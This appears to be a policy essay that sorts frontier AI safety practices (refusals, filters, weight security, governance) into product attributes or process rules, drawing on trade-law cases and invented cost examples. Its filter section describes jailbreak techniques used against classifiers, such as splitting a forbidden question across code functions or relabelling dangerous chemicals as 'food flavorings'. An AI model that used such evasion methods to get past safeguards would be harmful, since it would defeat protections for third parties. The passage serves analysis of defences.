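# Frontier AI Safety Practices as Product Attributes or Production-Process Rules

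## Product rules, process rules and the practices to be sorted

Governments can regulate a good by what it is or by how it is made. A limit on a car's emissions is a product rule, and a limit on the car factory's emissions is a process rule. Trade lawyers and scholars of regulatory competition (the study of how governments adjust their rules when firms and goods can cross borders) have used this distinction for decades, mostly for pollution, food safety and labour law. It also applies, though imperfectly, to the safety practices of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Customers encounter some of these practices when they use a model, such as its refusal to help with certain requests, but not others, such as the protection of the computers that store it.

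### The car and the car factory

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), usually called Euro 7, sets the emission standards a manufacturer must meet to get a type of car approved. It keeps the Euro 6 limits for nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, which are 60 milligrams per kilometre for petrol cars and 80 for diesels, according to *Euro 7* (2024), a briefing by the clean transport research group ICCT. The limits apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later, according to the European Commission, with a longer delay for small manufacturers.

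Other rules cover the painting of the same car. Solvent evaporates as the paint dries, and the European Union has set emission levels for paint shops that correspond to the best available techniques. As a yearly average, these are 8 to 15 grams of solvent vapour per square metre of surface in a new plant and 8 to 30 grams in an existing one. A driver would struggle to tell whether a car came from a plant that emits 10 grams or one that emits 40. Product and process are still not entirely separate here, because a plant can comply with or without changing the coating on the car. One of the listed techniques is water-based paint, which changes the coating. Another is to apply three coats without drying the layers in between, which a plant can do while still using solvent-based paint.

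One statute can contain both kinds of rule. The American Clean Air Act sets national pollution standards for new cars and for new factories and power plants (Legal Planet, *A Design Flaw in the Clean Air Act*, 2022).

A product rule requires a product attribute, which is a feature of what the buyer receives. A process rule governs how a company makes its product or runs itself, and following it need not change the product. Stewart's *Environmental Regulation and International Competitiveness* classes limits on pesticide residues in food and taxes on the lead content of fuel as product measures, and limits on what a plant discharges into a river and laws that make mining companies restore the land as process measures. Trade lawyers call the ways of making goods "processes and production methods" and have fought over them in disputes about import bans.

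The category has grown since environmental lawyers introduced it. In *What Have We Learned?*, the political scientist Scharpf (2001) extends it to every rule or tax that raises the cost of production without making the product more or less attractive to the consumer, including rules on working time, paid maternity leave, minimum wages and protection against dismissal. This wider sense is more useful for AI companies because several of the practices at issue concern how a company treats its staff and makes decisions.

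### Why scholars drew the line

Product rules and process rules differ in what happens at the border. Goods must meet a market's product rules wherever they are made, and the government can turn away those that fail. Manufacturers also dislike making several versions of one product. Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, describe the California effect, a term Vogel had coined earlier. Under this effect, exporters that have already adapted to a large, strict market gain if their home government adopts the same standard, because they can then make more uniform products and their domestic rivals have to catch up. Cars are the usual example. Licensing a car is expensive, so firms want to do it once, and when California tightened its exhaust limits, most American states followed quickly, according to Holzinger and Knill in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*.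 They expect standards to rise this way only where the strict country may lawfully keep out non-complying goods, and where firms and governments gain more from a common standard than they would save with a lax one.

A process rule gives a government no such hold over foreign sellers. Holzinger and Knill give the example of a strict limit on sulphur dioxide, which forces steel makers to fit filters to their furnaces. Foreign competitors don't pay for filters, so the government comes under pressure to relax the limit. It cannot block the cheaper steel for poor quality because, as Scharpf put it in a passage that Vogel and Kagan quote, nobody can distinguish it from steel made in a clean furnace. Scharpf (1997), in *Balancing Positive and Negative Integration*, called the loss of competitiveness a "killer argument" against any country's raising such standards alone. Common international rules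 are also hard to get, since countries with lax rules would give up an advantage, and Stewart adds that compliance with them is much harder to monitor. These authors therefore expect strict product rules to spread and strict process rules to stay where they are or sink towards the lowest common level. This expectation is the reason for sorting the rules, though whether events have borne it out is a separate question.

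Suppose a country with a large market wants AI developers everywhere to adopt some safety practice. If the practice is part of the product, the country can make it a condition of sale, and a foreign developer may find it simplest to adopt it for all its customers. If it is part of the production process, the country can impose it on developers within its territory, who then bear a cost that their foreign rivals do not.

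### How a developer makes and sells a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. It first gathers an enormous body of text and computer code, often with images and sound, and decides what to keep. In pre-training, a program predicts each next piece of this material from what came before. After every batch of predictions, the program adjusts a very large set of numbers to make its next predictions slightly better. A full run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting system has learned a great deal about the world but mostly just continues any text it receives.

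Post-training turns that system into something a company can sell. The developer trains the same numbers further on a smaller, more targeted set of material: example answers written by people, ratings that people or other AI systems give to competing answers, and exercises whose results a program can check. At this stage the model learns to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and the developer teaches it most of what it will decline to do. Pre-training and post-training are not strictly separate, and a developer may go back and do more of either.

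Model weights are the numbers adjusted during training. They are stored in a large computer file, and anyone who has the file can run or alter the model without the developer's help or consent. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the whole training run and needs only the chips to run the model.

Developers test a model before selling it, and often during training. Some evaluations measure ordinary skill. Others probe for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, or check whether users can get round the model's restrictions. Many developers publish results in a system card, the report that comes out with a model. Staff may already be using the model by then. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without sale. Uses include writing software, running experiments, and producing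 or grading training material for the company's next model.

Customers get the model in one of two ways, and the difference will matter for nearly every practice on the list. Most often the developer keeps the weights on its own or a cloud company's computers and sells access through a chat application or a connection to the customer's software. The developer can then filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, close an account, or change the model overnight. Alternatively, the developer publishes the weights. Anyone can then download them and run the model on their own machines, where the developer's filters and monitoring do not operate, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also train the model further, and a modest amount of extra training can be enough to remove its refusals.

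Safeguards are protections that restrict what users can get out of a model. They comprise refusal training, filters on requests and answers, monitoring and limits on access. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties stronger protections to more dangerous model capabilities. If tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place before the company goes further. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had published a framework, under titles such as "preparedness framework" and "responsible scaling policy". Each framework is a bundle of practices, covering the security of the weights and who in the company decides, as well as safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues found many of the commitments vague, and the inclusion of a practice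 in a framework does not show that the company follows it.

### The practices

Nine practices need sorting. The table gives each with the point at which it enters the making or selling of a model.

| Practice | What the developer does | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal behaviour | Trains the model to decline certain requests | Mainly post-training |
| Output filters | Runs a separate check on answers and blocks some of them | Delivery through an interface |
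| Access limits | Restricts who may use a model, or some of its abilities, and how much | Sale and delivery |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities and for weak safeguards | During training, before release and after |
| Weight security | Guards the weights against theft | From the first training run onwards |
| Internal governance | Fixes who decides about risk, who may object and who audits | The company as a whole |
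| Whistleblower rules | Protects staff who report dangers | The company as a whole |
| Training-data choices | Leaves out or adds material, for instance by removing texts on dangerous pathogens | Before and during training |
| Internal deployment controls | Limits and monitors the use of the model inside the company | Before or without sale |

Six of the nine practices look easy to sort. Refusals, filters and access limits look like product attributes, because customers who ask for something forbidden encounter them while using what they paid for. Weight security, internal governance and whistleblower rules seem to be process rules, close to the rules on dismissal and working time in Scharpf's list. Some of these first impressions may change because of how models are sold. A customer who uses a model through an interface is buying something closer to a service than to a car, and Scharpf writes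 that for services customers consume while the provider performs them, "the process is the product".

Evaluations, training-data choices and internal deployment controls look harder to classify, because four criteria may well conflict: whether the practice leaves a trace in what the customer gets, where the harm arises, whether a buyer could check the practice, and whether a seller could follow it for one market only.

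An evaluation does not by itself change the model, but a bad result may lead the developer to retrain it, add a filter or hold back the release. Customers also receive the published results with the product.

Rules on training data govern the start of production, but they can also affect the product. A model that was not trained on certain texts may be unable to answer certain questions, and a customer could notice that. Scharpf met a similar difficulty with rules on cattle feed. These rules concern production, but after the scare over BSE, or mad cow disease, consumers saw them as rules about the quality of the beef.

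Internal deployment controls apply to a model that the company may not have put on sale, but they can still bear on products. The model used internally is often the one that customers will get later, or a close relative of it, and it may be helping to make the next. Scharpf's nearest case is the machine tool. Workplace safety is a matter of process for the factory that uses the tool, but it depends mostly on the tool itself, which its manufacturer sells in many countries, so he treats such rules as product rules in effect. A frontier developer both makes the model and uses it, whereas Scharpf's tool maker and factory are different firms.

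## Four tests for separating product from process

Four tests can separate product rules from process rules, and they may conflict over evaluations, training data and internal deployment. People who sort rules usually rely on one test, often without stating which. The tests come from different fields, and nobody designed them to agree.

### The trace test

Under the trace test, a practice is a product attribute if following it makes any difference to what the seller delivers. Trade law comes closest to an official version. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, governs the technical rules that countries impose on goods. Its first annex defines these as rules that lay down "product characteristics or their related processes and production methods". A law requiring batteries to be rechargeable concerns a characteristic. A law on how a mill must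 heat-treat steel for bridge cables concerns a related method, because the treatment determines the cable's strength. A limit on the mill's smoke concerns a method with no such link to the product. Lawyers call heat treatment a product-related process or production method (PPM) and smoke control a non-product-related one.

Almost anything a manufacturer does can count as a process or production method (PPM). A US draft definition, circulated as GATT's *Processes and Production Methods* (1989), covered any planned action that moves a product towards its final state, and listed inspection and testing alongside mechanical and chemical operations. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the 1947 treaty on trade in goods from which the WTO grew.

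The trace test became famous through a dispute over tuna. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, recounts how the American Marine Mammal Protection Act barred tuna from countries that could not show that their fleets killed dolphins at a rate comparable to the American fleet's. Mexico, which had not been certified as meeting this standard, complained under GATT, and in 1991 a GATT panel found in its favor. Article III of the treaty lets a country regulate products as it likes, provided that it treats foreign goods no worse than "like" domestic ones. The panel held that the dolphin rule did not regulate products, because fishing methods "could not possibly affect tuna as a product", and so treated it as a ban on Mexican tuna. The panel also refused to excuse the ban under the treaty's exceptions for animal life and natural resources, since the United States was trying to influence conduct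 outside its jurisdiction.

A GATT panel reasoned similarly about a Minnesota tax credit for small breweries. It saw no relevant difference between beer from small and large breweries, and the United States had not claimed that a brewery's size affected the beer.

GATT's members never adopted the tuna ruling, so it bound nobody, but trade specialists widely took it as a statement of the law. Its practical meaning changed with the next big dispute, over a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing gear that spares sea turtles. Howse and Regan (2000), in *The Product/Process Distinction*, explain that the WTO's Appellate Body, its highest tribunal, faulted the United States for applying the ban in a way that discriminated unjustifiably between countries. But the tribunal also found that a ban is not automatically unjustifiable because it makes market access depend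 on the exporting country's policies. It did not decide whether a rule on fishing gear could count as a regulation of products under Article III, because the United States chose not to argue the point on appeal.

Turtle-friendly nets leave no trace on the shrimp, so they fail the trace test, yet after this ruling a government may still be able to require them. The tuna panel had used the test to decide what was lawful. For AI, the test is suited only to classifying rules as product or process rules, not to deciding whether they are lawful.

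For AI models the test also has to be more exact, because a model has no chemical composition to compare. The formulation that follows is an adaptation for AI models; it does not come from a treaty, a tribunal or a legal scholar. Let x be a request that a buyer may send to the system as delivered. Most models pick their words partly at random, so one request can bring different responses, and what the buyer gets for x is a probability distribution over responses. Write P₁(· | x) for that distribution when the developer follows the practice and P₀(· | x) for the distribution when it does not, with all else fixed. The practice is a product attribute if

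P₁(· | x) ≠ P₀(· | x) for at least one request x.

If the two distributions match for every request, the practice belongs to the process alone.

"May send" has to mean "is able to send", because buyers often agree in the terms of use not to ask for the things that refusals block. A response can be a refusal, an error message or silence. "All else fixed" excludes indirect effects. A developer that spends more on locks and guards may have less to spend on training, and its model may be worse as a result, but that doesn't make the locks part of the model. The phrase also has to hold chance events in training fixed. Two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models, so without this condition every practice would seem to affect the model.

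Any difference counts, however small. For a given request, its size is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two versions assign to any set of responses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model declines a request for help growing a dangerous microbe 98% of the time with refusal training and 35% of the time without it. The gap for that request is then at least 0.63. The difference would still count if the gap were zero for every other request, such as one for a cake recipe.

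### The harm test

Under the harm test, a practice is a product matter if the harm it prevents would arise when someone uses the product, and a process matter if the harm would arise while someone makes it. Kysar draws the distinction this way, contrasting information on whether a good threatens to harm its user with information on whether its production harmed workers, animals or the environment.

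This distinction became important through environmental policy, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, took up PPMs in a work programme on trade and environment. The OECD's *Processes and Production Methods (PPMs)* (1997) sets out a conceptual framework for trade measures based on them. Its definition, which Kysar quotes, covers how people manufacture or process products and how they extract or harvest natural resources, but not how buyers use the products. A later OECD paper reviews climate policies tied to the greenhouse gases that particular products cause over their life cycle, and it classes these policies as measures on non-product-related PPMs. For example, two litres of vehicle fuel made from crops can burn identically even if one came from an old field and the other from newly cleared forest.

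The trace test and the harm test agree about the fuel, the steel mill's smoke and the car's exhaust. They disagree about water-based car paint, which leaves a trace in the coating, although the solvent vapour it prevents would escape in the plant. They can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a law requires a brake-pad maker to keep records of every batch so that it can recall faulty ones. The harm would occur when the pads are in use, but the pads are the same with or without the records.

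Using a product can harm people other than the user. Howse and Regan imagine two versions of a consumer good, one of which pollutes when used. The versions cost the same and work equally well, and the pollution affects only other people, so a selfish customer has no reason to prefer the clean one. Much of the harm that model developers try to prevent with refusals also falls on others, since the victim of a fraud or cyberattack is seldom the person who bought access to the model. The harm test should therefore depend on when the injury happens, regardless of who suffers it.

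Howse and Regan also make an argument that threatens the test. A shop that sells a tin of tuna will normally restock from the same source, so buying dolphin-unsafe tuna tends to encourage another dolphin-unsafe catch. In their view, the harm done by that next catch is a consequence of the purchase. If so, nearly every production harm is also a consumption harm, and the test no longer separates the two. One can still separate them by looking only at where the injury occurs, which for the dolphin is at sea, before anyone eats the tuna. But the argument does show that buyers contribute to production harms, which gives their governments a reason to regulate what they buy.

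A more serious weakness is that the test can't classify a practice that prevents harm in both production and use. A pesticide ban, for example, protects both farm workers and the people who eat the crop.

### The buyer-check test

A practice passes the buyer-check test if a buyer could find out, by inspecting or using the product, that the maker followed it. The idea comes from the economics of information. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities a shopper can judge before buying, such as a coat's colour, from qualities that show only in use, such as how well the coat wears. Economists call goods judged mainly in the first way search goods and those judged mainly in the second way experience goods. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which a buyer cannot judge even after use. Examples include whether a mechanic replaced a part that needed replacing and whether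 tuna is dolphin-safe, since it tastes the same either way.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, explain that sellers of credence goods compete on what customers can perceive, such as price, and that customers may then lose trust in the market or the better sellers may leave it. Safety regulation, industry standards and reputation can all repair the damage. They think it likely that some AI systems are credence goods, especially if quality includes freedom from discrimination. For example, an employer who uses software to rank job applicants sees the rankings but cannot easily tell whether the software would have ranked the same people differently had they belonged to another group.

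The buyer-check test is stricter than the trace test, because a difference can exist without anyone being able to find it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a practice changes a model's response to one in every million requests of the kind a customer sends. A customer who sends a thousand requests has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a changed response, and would need to send about three million for a 95 per cent chance. Even then, the customer would have no response from a version of the model without the practice to compare it with.

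The result also depends on who is checking. A chemist with a laboratory can detect a residue that a shopper can't taste, and a security researcher can find weaknesses in a model that an office worker would never encounter. A fair reading of the test gives the buyer the access that comes with the sale and any instruments a determined customer could hire, but not entry to the factory. Labels and certificates don't count either, because they record what somebody else saw there. Customs officers who have only the goods in front of them are in much the same position as buyers, which is why Scharpf's steel from a dirty furnace can cross a border unnoticed.

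### The split test

A practice passes the split test if a company can follow it for one market's buyers and drop it for the rest. If the test is taken literally, nearly every practice passes, since a company could always build a second factory. The useful version of the test is whether the company would save money by limiting the practice to the market that demands it.

Siegmann and Anderljung worked out this comparison for AI before the European Union adopted its AI Act. They were studying the Brussels effect, in which companies apply European rules to products they sell elsewhere, much as car makers did with California's rules. They treat development as a sequence of steps that ends with the interface customers see. If a company wants one version that obeys a rule and another that does not, the fork is the point in this sequence where the two versions separate.

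The earlier in production the fork comes, the more likely a company is to sell the compliant version everywhere. A late fork is cheap. For example, a company can comply with a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines by adding a line of text that only Europeans see. After European rules changed in 2018, Tesla used a software update to reduce the functions of its Autopilot driver assistance there and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. An early fork is expensive. If a rule requires less biased training data, the company may have to collect new data and train the whole system again. It then has two systems to maintain and loses some of the savings from spreading one system over all its customers.

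Suppose a developer sells a model in a strict market and elsewhere, and has already decided to obey the strict market's rules there. For each rule, it can either extend the required practice to all customers or make a second version of the model without it. The second version costs S to make and maintain. Extending the practice costs R in running expenses elsewhere and L in lost sales to customers elsewhere who dislike it. The developer makes the second version if S is smaller than R + L.

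The strict market's first rule requires a filter that checks the model's answers. The second rule requires the developer to exclude a body of text from the training data. All figures are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Answer filter | Text left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| S: second version | 1 (checking where each customer is) | 220 (200 for a second training run, 20 for upkeep) |
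| R: running the practice elsewhere | 8 | 0 |
| L: sales lost elsewhere | 5 | 30 |
| R + L | 13 | 30 |
| Cheaper course | Split | One version for everyone |

The developer switches the filter off outside the strict market and saves 12 million dollars. The missing text stays missing for everyone, because a second training run would cost 190 million more than it saved. This second result holds only if retraining is the only way to make the other version. Siegmann and Anderljung note that duplication could cost much less if a company can meet a rule by adjusting a model after its main training. If the developer could restore the missing knowledge for its other customers with 5 million dollars of extra training, S would fall to 25 million, just below the 30 million in lost sales, and the developer would make separate versions.

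The table omits some drawbacks of splitting. The company has to work out which market each customer belongs to, usually from an IP address, and if regulators punish mistakes heavily it will pay for a more reliable method. It cannot reuse all of its compliance documents for the second version. Splitting may also hurt its reputation. Consumers and campaigners have criticised Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, and Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism.

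Producers can also split their production process by market. Howse and Regan discuss the legal scholar Howard Chang's argument that if one country accepts only shrimp caught with turtle-friendly nets, foreign fishermen can send it the turtle-friendly shrimp they already catch and fill their other orders with shrimp from ordinary nets. The strict country's shoppers would then have a clear conscience, but no more turtles would be protected. Howse and Regan doubt that this would happen on a large scale. Turtle-friendly shrimp generally costs more to catch, so little of it can be on sale where nobody pays extra for it.

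If a factory makes cars for every market on one line, an air filter on its roof applies to the production of all the cars or none of them. Whether a company can follow a practice for some markets and not others therefore depends on how it has arranged its work. Doing so may be easier with a product attribute than with a process.

### Milk from hormone-treated cows

The four tests give different answers for milk from cows treated with a genetically engineered growth hormone. The American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the hormone, a copy of one that cows produce naturally, in 1993. Dairy farmers inject it to raise a cow's milk output by up to 10 per cent. The FDA concluded that the milk was safe and did not differ significantly from other milk. Vermont still required a blue dot to mark products from treated cows, and a sign in the shop to explain the dot and report the FDA's finding.

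A buyer can't check milk for the hormone because cows make a natural version of it and no test could tell the two apart, as the state of Ohio conceded in a later case about hormone labels. Ohio therefore required a dairy that advertised milk from untreated cows to hold signed statements from farmers, weight tickets from the farms and audit records from its plant.

The harm test gives a mixed result. In his dissent in *International Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Amestoy* (1996), the dairy industry's challenge to Vermont's law, Judge Pierre Leval gave the public's reasons for wanting labels. People worried about the health of the cows, and the hormone's warning label listed udder infections and reproductive disorders. They also worried that more milk would mean lower prices and fewer small farms, and some objected to the genetic engineering of food as such. These concerns are about production, but people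 also feared that drinking the milk might harm them in the long run, which is a concern about use.

Dairies can follow the practice for some of their milk and not the rest without much trouble. By 2010 many dairies had agreements with suppliers to deliver only milk from untreated cows, and certified organic dairies had to use such milk anyway. A dairy could keep this milk separate and send it wherever customers asked for it.

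The remaining test is the trace test, on which the experts and the courts disagreed. According to the industry, as quoted in Science News, milk from treated cows contains no more of the hormone than other milk. The FDA advised dairies to make "production claims", such as "from cows not treated with" the hormone, and to avoid "composition claims", such as "hormone free", which might suggest that the milk itself was different. Ohio went further and banned composition claims as misleading. A federal appeals court struck down the ban in *Int'l Dairy Foods Ass'n v. Boggs*, in an opinion by Judge Gilman (2010). The court found that the milk did differ in composition, because treatment raised the level of another natural hormone, which in high amounts is linked to several cancers, and the number of cells that make milk turn sour sooner. The evidence came from groups that opposed Ohio's rule, so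 it was hardly neutral. If this evidence was correct, the injections are a product attribute under the trace test, even though they happen during production.

Gilman's second point, which matters beyond milk, was that a trace may exist even if nobody can detect it. Nobody had found the engineered hormone in milk from treated cows, but perhaps only because scientists had not yet devised a good enough test.

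The judges in Vermont's case disagreed over much the same thing. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the majority held that what it called "consumer curiosity" was not enough to justify the law, and that the state needed a more substantial concern, such as health or safety. Leval replied that a short study cannot rule out long-term effects. He cited a review by Congress's audit office of 198 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, 102 of which turned out after approval to carry serious risks. The majority had treated the absence of a proven difference as proof that none existed. Anyone who applies the trace test to an AI model will be tempted to do the same, since evaluators can try only a small share of the requests that customers might send.

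### Objections to the distinction

Howse and Regan call the distinction an "illusory basis" for limiting what countries do through trade policy. They argue partly from the treaty's wording, since Article III applies to laws "affecting" the sale of products, and a rule on fishing methods plainly affects the sale of tuna. They also reject the idea that two products are alike if they are physically the same. Two chemicals may differ by a single atom, but nobody would call them like products if one is a nerve poison. Howse and Regan consider products alike when they do not differ in any way that matters to a policy with an honest, non-protectionist purpose. On that reading, dolphin-safe and dolphin-unsafe tuna can be unlike products even if they are physically identical.

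They add that a government could satisfy the treaty without banning anything. For example, it could allow shops to sell dolphin-unsafe tuna only on Thursdays, wherever the fish came from. Domestic and foreign tuna would face the same condition, and Article III requires only equal treatment.

Defenders of the distinction fear letting countries regulate foreign production through their import rules. Kysar quotes the trade lawyer John Jackson's warning that this would open "a Pandora's box of problems". Any producer that wanted protection from foreign competition could find something to dislike in how foreigners make their goods. Howse and Regan accept that some process rules are disguised protectionism, and that the share may be higher than among product rules. But governments disguise protection as product rules too, and in both cases the remedy is to examine the rule's purpose and effects.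 Their legal argument is strong, and the turtle ruling moved some way toward it. But the argument does not show that the distinction is unreal, and Howse and Regan need the distinction themselves to describe goods that "differ only in their processing histories". They deny that such a difference makes a law presumptively illegal, and someone can agree with them and still use the trace test to sort an AI developer's practices.

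Kysar objects to the distinction itself, which he finds "too thin". Its defenders assume that sensible buyers care about what a product does, and that caring about its origins is a mistake activists or rival firms may exploit. As evidence of confusion, they can cite an American survey in which only 44 per cent of respondents disagreed with a statement that genetically modified tomatoes contain genes while ordinary ones do not. Kysar offers three reasons why buyers may care about processes. Some want to encourage or discourage a way of making things. Some get more satisfaction from a purchase when it fits their views on a public issue. Others see buying as a moral act, whatever its effects. He cites two writers on economics and ethics who observe that a delicious apple pie known to be stolen isn't the same object as a similar pie received as a gift.

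Buyers' concern about a practice does not work as a test of whether it is a product attribute. The same practice would be an attribute for one customer and not for the next, and a newspaper story could reclassify it overnight. Somebody cares about every practice on an AI developer's list, so none would count as process rules. Buyers' concerns do have some relevance in trade law, where consumers' tastes and habits are among the criteria that tribunals use to decide whether products are alike.

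Kysar's argument is a stronger objection to the expectation that process rules don't spread beyond the places that adopt them. Many American dairies stopped accepting milk from hormone-treated cows, although the FDA permitted the hormone. Shoppers had asked for milk from untreated cows and could identify it by its label, so the practice spread without a government ban on the hormone. When buyers can't check a practice themselves, it can spread this way only as long as they trust whoever vouches for the label.

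### Why the trace test is the definition

The trace test defines "product attribute" because its result depends only on what the seller delivers. The results of the other tests can change while the product stays the same. If a laboratory found a way to tell the engineered hormone from the natural one, the buyer-check result for milk would reverse, though the milk itself would be unchanged. Cheaper computer chips could reverse a split-test result by making a second training run worthwhile. The harm test can classify one practice as both product and process, as it does with the hormone.

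The definition has two drawbacks. It counts trivial differences, and since almost any change to the training material alters some answer slightly, it will class many training choices as product attributes on weak grounds. It is also hard to apply from outside, because it compares a version of the model made with the practice to one made without it, and usually only the developer could produce both. The developer can simply turn a filter off, but testing a training choice may take a second training run that no one will pay for, so the classification has to rest on smaller experiments and inference. The size of the gap between the two distributions is therefore worth reporting wherever someone has measured it.

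A government choosing rules for AI developers needs the other three tests as well as the trace test. If the harm arises during production, rules that cover only what buyers receive may miss it. If buyers cannot check a practice, they have to rely on documents, auditors or inspectors with access to the company, even where the practice leaves a trace. If a company can cheaply make separate versions for different markets, a rule in one market may do nothing for customers elsewhere. In the invented example, both the filter and the missing text are product attributes, but the filter reaches only the strict market's customers, while the missing text affects customers everywhere. Strict product rules are expected to spread across borders because manufacturers dislike making several versions. That dislike is strong where the versions diverge early in production and weak where a company can change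 the product by region with a software setting.

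## What a buyer receives: refusals, filters and access terms

The trace test depends on what the seller delivers, which is clear for a car or a tin of tuna. For an AI model there are at least three possible answers, and a safeguard can be part of the product under one but not under another.

### What counts as the product

Under the narrowest definition, the product is the file of weights. Refusal training is then part of the product because it changes the weights, but a filter on the developer's servers is not. Under a wider definition, the product is the whole system that turns a request into a response, including any filters. Under the widest, it is a continuing service that also includes updates, account rules and the developer's power to withdraw the model.

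Customers of a hosted model in practice buy the service. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then suspended access to both and later restored it. In August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company narrowed the filter that had been diverting almost every biology question away from Fable 5. Customers who had changed nothing began to get answers that Fable 5 had not given them before.

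The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product for the purpose of compensating injuries, so makers of defective software must compensate the people it hurts. The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, a chart for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists software as a service and AI systems among the products in scope.

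Several provisions fit a model offered as a service better than one supplied as a file. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update within its control, and a company able to supply updates has that control by definition. A filter would probably count as a component, since that term covers intangible items integrated into a product.

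The rules also suit cases of AI misuse, because the injured person need not be the buyer and the involvement of a third party, such as a criminal, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. But only natural persons can claim, so a hospital company that lost its billing system in a cyberattack would get nothing under the directive. A patient hurt in the disruption might get compensation if a court found the model defective.

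American judges have less guidance, because product liability is mostly state law. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app over her teenage son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the ideas or expressions in its conversations. This was a trial court's ruling on a request to dismiss, so it binds no other court and holds nobody liable.

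The judge's distinction is hard to apply to safeguards. A missing age check looks like a defect in the app, but a model's failure to refuse when it should is harder to classify, because it is a design failure that consists entirely of text.

Liability law decides who pays after an injury, and it doesn't classify safety practices as product or process rules. But the directive and the Florida ruling both focus on what the customer uses rather than on the weights, and the trace test should do the same. For a hosted model, the product is everything that affects the responses an account receives, and for published weights it is the file.

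### Refusals trained into the model

Refusal training uses example answers and ratings during post-training to make a model more likely to refuse requests such as one for a working computer virus. Rewording the request can still get the model to comply. Wordings and tricks that get around a model's safeguards are called jailbreaks.

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. In the company's published cyber jailbreak test results, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Astra still failed to refuse about one prohibited request in twelve. The models differ in much besides refusal training, so the 32.5-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

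Refusal training passes the trace test because it changes the responses, and the harm it prevents arises in use. The buyer-check test is less conclusive, because a customer can provoke a refusal but cannot tell whether it came from training, a filter or hidden instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models reports that safety instructions of this kind on the company's own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

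A developer can vary those instructions by country at almost no cost because they are only text. Varying the training costs more, but Anthropic already produces a "helpful-only" version of each model, without safeguards, during training. A developer with such a version would have done much of the work of making a more compliant model to sell in a lax market. Both models would share the same pre-training run and diverge in post-training, so the company would pay for pre-training only once. Its main concerns would be upkeep, misuse and its reputation.

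### Filters that check requests and answers

A classifier is a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags forbidden content. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples that it generates from written rules about what to allow. Its first generation used one classifier for requests and another for answers. These cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper that includes a survey of how the big developers screen their traffic.

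Attackers then found ways to exploit the separation between the two classifiers. Some scattered a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it. Others had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic replaced the pair with one classifier that reads each answer together with its request. The new classifier was harder to evade, but it needed a larger model to read every answer, which increased the computation used for filtering by about half.

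They then reduced the computation in two steps. First, they put a lighter classifier in front of the original one, which then screened only the exchanges the lighter one flagged. The lighter classifier took about a third as much computation to run and passed on about a tenth of the traffic. If one run of the original classifier counts as 1, screening an average exchange takes 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43, and the lighter classifier accounts for 77 per cent of that. The remaining saving therefore had to come from the first stage. Second, in the final version, they used a probe for that stage. The probe is a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no computation.

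| Filter | Extra computation | Harmless requests refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 23.7% | 0.38% | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | about 36% | | 0.009 |
| Cheap classifier in front | about 7% | | 0.009 |
| Probe in front | about 1% | 0.05% | 0.005 |

The costs and refusal rates in the first and last rows come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The two middle costs are calculated from the ratios Cunningham and colleagues give. A serious breach is an attack that drew harmful detail on more than five of eight questions about weapons. The last column is only a rough guide because the models attacked, the questions and the rewards varied.

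The researchers measured the 0.05 per cent by running the filter on live traffic without letting it block anything. This is nearly the comparison the trace test calls for, in which the model and requests stay the same and only the filter changes. Averaged over ordinary traffic, the gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions is at most 0.0005. For a direct question about making a nerve agent, the gap should be close to 1, unless the model would have refused anyway.

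A customer who sent 1,000 harmless requests had about a 98 per cent chance of at least one wrongful refusal at the older rate, and has about a 39 per cent chance at the newer one. These figures hold only if wrongful refusals are equally likely for every customer, but a toxicologist will get far more of them than a copywriter.

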